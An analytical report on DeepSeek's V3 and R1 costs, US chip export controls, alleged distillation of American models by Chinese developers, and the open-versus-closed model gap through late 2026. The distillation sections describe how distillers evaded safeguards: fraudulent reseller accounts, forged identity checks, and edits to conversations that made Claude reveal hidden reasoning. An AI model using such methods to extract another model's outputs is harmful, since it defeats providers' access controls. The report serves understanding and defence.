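DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying this procedure directly to V3. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it checked and revised its work more often. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on several thousand cleaned-up examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 solved reasoning problems, trained V3 on these and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

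R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for o1, but 30.1 percent on a test of obscure facts, compared with 47.0 for o1. Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek listed scores for both models.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It published a similar calculation for R1 in September 2025, alongside a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

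| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek itself warned that the $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data collection, and the purchase of the chips, most of which the company ran in its own data centres. The figure is credible as the price of the final training run alone. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, also checked the arithmetic and found it plausible.

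Many commentators compared the cost of this one training run with American companies' entire budgets. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he considered it a better model than V3, which he placed close to American models 7 to 10 months older. On those figures, V3 was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. R1's low price is also a poor measure of efficiency. DeepSeek charged about $2 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI thinks most of that difference was OpenAI's profit margin.

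DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain. Patel and colleagues believed that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and shared them with High-Flyer. They estimated that its servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. Fifty thousand chips could have supplied all of V3's chip-hours in less than two and a half days.

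These estimates come from one firm, SemiAnalysis, and the sources that seem to confirm them are not independent. Amodei took his figure of 50,000 chips from SemiAnalysis. The head of another American AI company claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but Stratechery guessed that he had misread a post by Patel about Hopper chips in general. The estimate also includes about 10,000 actual H100s, which DeepSeek could only have obtained through smuggling. Nvidia, however, said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls.

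If the total is roughly right, DeepSeek is a poor example of a company that made up for a lack of chips with ingenuity. Amodei guessed that its chip stock was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. DeepSeek's efficient methods also took compute to develop. Patel and colleagues report that a team spent several months and a good deal of chip time on the compressed attention memory alone.

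### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It published the model's test scores and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its "chain of thought", the reasoning the model writes out before answering, but did not explain how. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for what it called "competitive advantage". Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on them. R1 appeared 130 days later, with downloadable weights and a description of the method.

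DeepSeek probably needed less time than that. Its report on V3 says that V3's post-training used reasoning examples from a model in the R1 series, so some version of R1 must have existed by December. R1 had caught up with o1, but by the time DeepSeek released it, OpenAI had already shown results from o3, which Patel and colleagues considered far more capable than either model.

DeepSeek may have found the method largely by itself. In early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, it published the procedure of scoring attempts against one another as part of its work on mathematics. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek developed most of R1's components that year, and that the hardest part was building a base model as good and cheap as V3.

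OpenAI's announcement of o1 must have helped DeepSeek, though nobody can measure by how much. Every competitor now knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and roughly how well. A company with limited compute could commit to the approach with less fear that it would fail. OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 without revealing at least that such a model was possible.

DeepSeek also drew on a large body of published research, as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, noted in a post quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. R1's training procedure simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of the engineering techniques behind V3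 were not new, but that combining them successfully was remarkable.

OpenAI's explanation was that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of this. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial" but gave no details. US agencies made allegations about DeepSeek in 2026.

DeepSeek acknowledges some indirect copying. Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, they told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out that it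 had, but pointed out that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's training method works without such examples.

Researchers can also pass on secrets in conversation. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Heim said that someone could learn very valuable methods at the right parties in San Francisco. No public evidence links DeepSeek to such leaks. Patel and colleagues report that it recruits only in China, so its staff are less likely to have brought secrets from American employers.

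Hiding o1's chains of thought probably did deny rivals a shortcut. DeepSeek found that it could turn much smaller models into good reasoners just by training them on its 800,000 examples, without further reinforcement learning. A rival with similar material from o1 could have done the same. But the longer route was cheap for a company that already had V3. R1's final runs used $294,000 worth of chip time, although earlier experiments must have added to the cost.

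The evidence suggests that DeepSeek was already working in the right direction and became more confident when OpenAI announced its results. If so, tighter secrecy about o1's method would probably have delayed R1 by a few months at most. It might have delayed a competitor longer if that company lacked a strong base model or experience with this kind of training.

Later reasoning models may be harder to match. Amodei described early 2025 as a "crossover point", when companies had spent so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could afford that. He expected this opportunity to disappear as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Patel and colleagues also expected followers to take longer to catch up.

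### Had efficiency beaten the chip controls?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. V3 offers some support for this, since DeepSeek put great effort into working around the H800's links, which were slow only because of the American rules. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money, but the restrictions on advanced chips. Lin and Heim add that if scarcity produced better methods, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field.

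Amodei denied that V3 was a breakthrough in cost. He estimated that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 trailed the leading American models by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth (1/4 × 1/2) as much as American models from a year earlier. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost about $5 million.

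Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimated that by V3's release, 21 months after GPT-4's, the final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million. It assumed that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months and that chips also improve. The same halving rate gives about $7 million if GPT-4 cost the reported $78 million and chips double in performance for the same price every two years. V3's $5.6 million lies between the two estimates, although V3 was also somewhat better than the original GPT-4.

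DeepSeek's methods were important even though V3 was on trend. Costs fall largely because developers find better methods, and a company can only keep up with the trend if it finds or learns them too. By then, leading American companies had stopped publishing most of their methods, yet Epoch AI judged DeepSeek to be only about six months behind them in efficiency. Either DeepSeek's researchers were nearly as inventive as the Americans, or the American companies had not kept their methods secret.

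Amodei and Heim both denied that DeepSeek's success meant the export controls had failed. Amodei even thought the company's mix of chips showed that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the restrictions began, and probably bought its H800s before those were banned. Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek, argued that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems to need by 2026 or 2027, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. He thought smugglers might be able to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth.

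Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, expected the controls to limit how many experiments Chinese companies could run and how many users they could serve before they kept those companies from building any single excellent model. DeepSeek's publications may even have helped American developers, who had more chips and could apply the same methods to larger training runs.

Later events mostly supported Amodei and Heim's view that chips still mattered. Chinese developers were still renting American chips abroad in late 2026, although DeepSeek was moving to Huawei's. But the gap had not widened, contrary to Amodei's expectation. 80,000 Hours estimated it at six and a half months, close to Epoch AI's January 2025 estimate for DeepSeek.

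## Copying through model outputs: the distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025 was the first of a series. By September 2026, American companies and agencies had accused most of the leading Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, sometimes on an enormous scale. Distillation could help explain why the gap between American and Chinese models is so small despite China's shortage of chips, and it works even when the American company's weights are secure.

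### What outputs can teach

To distill a rival's model (the teacher), a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers, discards the poor ones, and trains its own pre-trained model (the student) to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. If the saved text includes the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to imitate how the teacher breaks down a problem and checks its work. Such reasoning helps with almost any task, so many of the campaigns that American companies describe tried to extract it.

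The teacher model can also grade answers and write practice tasks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a rival can learn still more by asking a model to explain its grades. A student trained on the teacher's tasks and grades learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's text.

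Distillation doesn't give the student's developer the teacher model's weights, or the code, data and experiments behind them. The developer therefore can't build the teacher's successor, and has to collect new outputs whenever the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the Chinese company MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

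The student model's size also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models, among other smaller models, on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compared the results. MATH, like AIME, is a mathematics test. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
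| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems but scored little better than guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are often weak at recalling facts, so a small student may learn a teacher's way of working more easily than its knowledge.

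A thief who had the teacher's weights could train a student much more efficiently. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and then picks one. Someone who sees only the text sees only the pick. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the student's. Training on text reduces

−log q(y)

for the one token y that the teacher happened to write. Training with the weights can reduce

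−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum covers every possible token. The second quantity is the average of the first over everything the teacher might have written at that point. One calculation with the weights therefore gives the student information that would otherwise take many sampled answers to estimate.

The thief could also read the teacher model's full reasoning, which companies now hide. It could generate as much text as its own chips allowed, and the company could not stop it by closing its accounts.

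### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs systematically, Just Security reports. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts.

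In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a larger campaign. The letter accused people affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures. All the numbers in the table are minimums.

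| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu AI) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
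| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods of different lengths, which makes it hard to compare companies. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek about 0.9 million a day over two weeks. Anthropic gave no counts for two other cases. It said SenseTime had bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller under another name, apparently to record its customers' conversations with American models.

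The counts probably overstate how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some customers, including a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thus unknowingly sent sensitive material to an American company. Forwarding could also distort comparisons between the two countries' models, because someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service might sometimes have been testing Claude. Testers can avoid this by running the model themselves when its weights are public.

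Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

The American government has since made similar accusations. In a White House memo in April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, to build Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's September report, however, Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line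 of Claude models.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, they believe the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say DeepSeek used American outputs to help train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had denied using reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to train R1.

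### The Chinese replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, calling the accusations baseless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies use everywhere, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said American companies' own reports show that they extensively distill Chinese models. It also accused some American companies of imposing unfair geographical restrictions on users, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength.

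The charge of double standards does not account for the companies' different terms. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distill it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. In its reply, the ministry also said nothing about fake accounts and mostly defended distillation in general rather than disputing what particular companies had done.

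Moonshot disputed the accusation about Kimi K3. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. But a better architecture doesn't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have designed a more efficient network and then used Claude's outputs in post-training.

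### How much of China's progress this explains

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it did not estimate how large a part. Epoch AI tried to estimate this in April 2026 and found only patchy evidence. After DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, they matched the MATH results of models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA the reduction in compute was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can explain at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

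Even a threefold saving is worth about five months (log 3 / log 12 of a year) if effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration. Without distillation, a gap of six and a half months might then be nearly a year. This estimate probably overstates the Chinese companies' relative gain, because American developers also train smaller models on the outputs of their own larger ones.

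A shortage of data is unlikely to limit the effect. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they contained over a trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepts that the data MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But he points out that good reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a company that distills must still build the systems for that training and pay for the compute. Chinese companies also put most of their research compute into experiments, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research. The agencies' description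 of distillation as the "core" of Chinese strategy therefore seems exaggerated, at least as an account of where the models' abilities come from.

The advisory's criticism that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation is also weaker than it sounds. Even at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, 4 billion tokens would have cost only $240,000. The omission is large only if one counts what OpenAI spent on developing the teacher model. That spending is relevant to who paid for the research, but it doesn't change what the same training run would cost another company that bought the outputs.

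Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This is true of the student's pre-training and any later reinforcement learning, but learning from the outputs takes little compute. For a model with V3's design, training on 100 billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^22 operations (6 × 37 billion × 100 billion), less than 1 percent of what V3's pre-training took. The American company's chips generate the answers, so distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from compute that someone else has already used.

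In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, which partially tests how important it was. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Before new American chip restrictions threatened a longer delay, Z.AI had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards and any other problems had delayed it by perhaps a month or two. A person with knowledge of Moonshot said that the safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

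These reports rest on a few anonymous sources, but they support a middle position. If the sources are right, outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were valuable enough that losing easy access to them disrupted two of China's leading developers. Yet neither developer stopped, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. The disruption is also an incomplete test of how much they depend on distillation, because there were still other models they could distill from. Cutting off every American model at once might delay Chinese developers by several months, though they would recover some of that time if they replaced the missing data with more reinforcement learning of their own.

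US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That is broadly right about distillation by itself, but Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, through a new method or more chips.

### An unclear offence

Distilling Claude without permission breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but it may not break any law written to protect technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) said it was uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. The service sends the model's answers to anyone with a working account, so a distiller doesn't need to break into its servers. American copyright law requires a human author, so it may not protect those answers. Companies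 that trained their own models on other people's writing are also in an awkward position to object, and Johnson calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems fraught.

The methods of access are easier to condemn. Anthropic says the networks behind the campaigns use stolen credit cards and false identities. But often resellers commit that fraud, and the company doing the distilling only buys access or recorded conversations from them. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

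Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. His draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or imposing financial sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Lohn thought the bill might be too weak to deter model theft, but that it could help make this kind of distillation explicitly illegal.

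Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Another bill, introduced in October, would have NIST, a federal standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidelines against them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the House referred this second bill to a committee.

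The government could blacklist companies without a new law, but trade relations with China have held it back. Uren cites a June report that the Commerce Department had prepared to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. He doubts that the United States has enough leverage to stop distillation.

### Defences and what they cost customers

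American companies have therefore relied mainly on their own defences. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original text, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. The summaries also make it harder for customers to find out where an answer went wrong. With a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new customers of its programming interface from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning. Distillers used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning, but software developers can have ordinary reasons for making them.

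Anthropic can also require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Uren is sceptical of these checks. He writes that resellers already supply forged documents and that, when those don't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Many of the resellers' customers are students, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use Claude. They can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because some resellers sell recordings of their conversations to AI developers. These sales are a sideline for the resellers, so their profitable trade would continue without distillation.

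Distillers can also be hard to tell from heavy users. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one exchange per account every 100 seconds. The agencies tell companies to look for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A programmer who leaves several AI agents working overnight may look much the same. Anthropic tries to solve this by looking for patterns across many accounts and tracing them to one organisation. But when it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

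The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse outputs. A company can vary its answers, shorten the reasoning, or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed that a user is distilling, it can alter the answers without telling them. Lohn mentions that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. However, a customer who is wrongly suspected pays for degraded answers and may never find out why. Adding random noise to all outputs avoids singling anyone out, but the agencies acknowledge that it can make a model less accurate and less useful for everyone.

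A defence at one company may also just push distillers to another. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after safeguards degraded the results. Z.AI's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about such campaigns, which should help them notice when a banned distiller moves to another company.

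The surest defence is to withhold the model from sale. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the public. But withholding a model gives up most of the revenue it could earn and gives rivals a stronger reason to steal the weights. Lohn told the commission that China can't try out Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it can do.

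Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented any of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, because the models were on public sale. The service answered the prompts as designed while the weights stayed on computers belonging to Anthropic and its suppliers. Securing the weights still denies a rival the complete model and an unlimited supply of its reasoning, but the rival can pay for a partial imitation within months. Weight security therefore protects more of a company's lead before it starts selling a model than afterward.

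## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap between open and closed models

Moonshot, which American officials accuse of distilling Claude, releases its own models for free. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model has about 3 trillion weights and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. By one calculation, it was three months behind the best American models on public sale in early December. Other estimates from 2026 put leading Chinese or open-weight models two to nine months behind.

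### From scores to months

To express the gap in months, analysts take an open-weight model's release date and subtract the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, applied this method to open-weight models from May 2024 onwards, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale. Scores from different versions of the firm's better-known Intelligence Index aren't comparable, because the firm replaces its tests every few months.

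K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level, which made the gap 64 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. None had by 3 December, when the gap was 93 days. The first figure would have been 52 days if measured to Moonshot's launch of the model instead of the publication of its weights.

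The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93 days measure how long ago a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's level, and don't predict how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the developer yaroslavvb, makes a similar point. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

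Small differences in score can also change the measured gap a lot. Suppose the best closed models scored 320 in January and 350 in May. An open-weight model that scores 320 in June is five months behind, while one that scores 321 is only one month behind. This may partly explain why Raschka's gaps at release range from 64 days for K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It tried to allow for errors in the scores by recalculating them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When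 Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months. The rule matters this much because the scores are so uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an error range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the same week.

### Why the estimates differ

Several other organisations have estimated the gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both track models' ability to hack computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, used data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

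| Estimate | Models | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 or 6 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight models, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models up to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
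| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The first two rows describe the same model. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It then estimated each model's ability with a method from school examinations:

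p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ, and σ converts the difference between θ and δ into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

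V4 Pro came within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six tests of science, mathematics and software repair. It trailed by 33 and 34 points on the two tests whose questions are not public, and by 39 on a hacking test. Developers may have trained their models on material close to the public tests, which would inflate their scores. But the private tests also covered different skills, such as abstract reasoning and translating whole programs between programming languages, so the results don't show whether the wider gaps reflect that training or V4 Pro's weakness in those skills.

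Artificial Analysis similarly changed its Intelligence Index five days after K3.1 Pro's launch. It moved 60 percent of the index's weight to private questions or hidden answers and gave practical tasks a larger share, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12, with K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than any other model on one component, a test of command-line work.

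The hacking estimates are for models other than K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI published its figure for GLM-5.3 a week before K3.1 Pro's launch, so it doesn't contradict Raschka's three-month figure. CAISI estimated the hacking ability of the earlier Kimi K3, but from a single test of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide.

Some estimates also involve judgement. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* discussed which closed models to match with V4 Pro on one test. V4 Pro was five months behind if matched with models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind, roughly twice the 95 days that Raschka's rule gives, because he expected it to do worse in practical use than on tests.

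All these figures exclude models that companies have not released to the public. Suppose an American developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer finishes one a month before release. If the American model comes out four months before the Chinese one, it was finished six months earlier, so the public figure is off by the difference between the two delays. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Anthropic likewise withholds its Mythos models from the public. Comparisons of publicly available models therefore probably understate the American lead, and the error may be largest in hacking, where companies have the most reason to restrict access.

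The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States. Amazon's Ergo is American and open, while Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

### Staying close with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay within months of them. Such a company might invent better methods, hire people who know them, copy published or leaked ideas, or train on its rivals' outputs. None of these narrows the gap unless it helps the smaller company more than the larger one, because a tenfold disadvantage in compute remains tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

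Moonshot has economised on compute. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the company says its new designs made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute and data into ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Epoch AI thinks scarce compute may push companies towards risky ideas that a rival would not try in a far more expensive training run. But it doubts that smaller companies find better methods faster overall, because the leaders can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws and reasoning models. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion weights, then a record for an open model.

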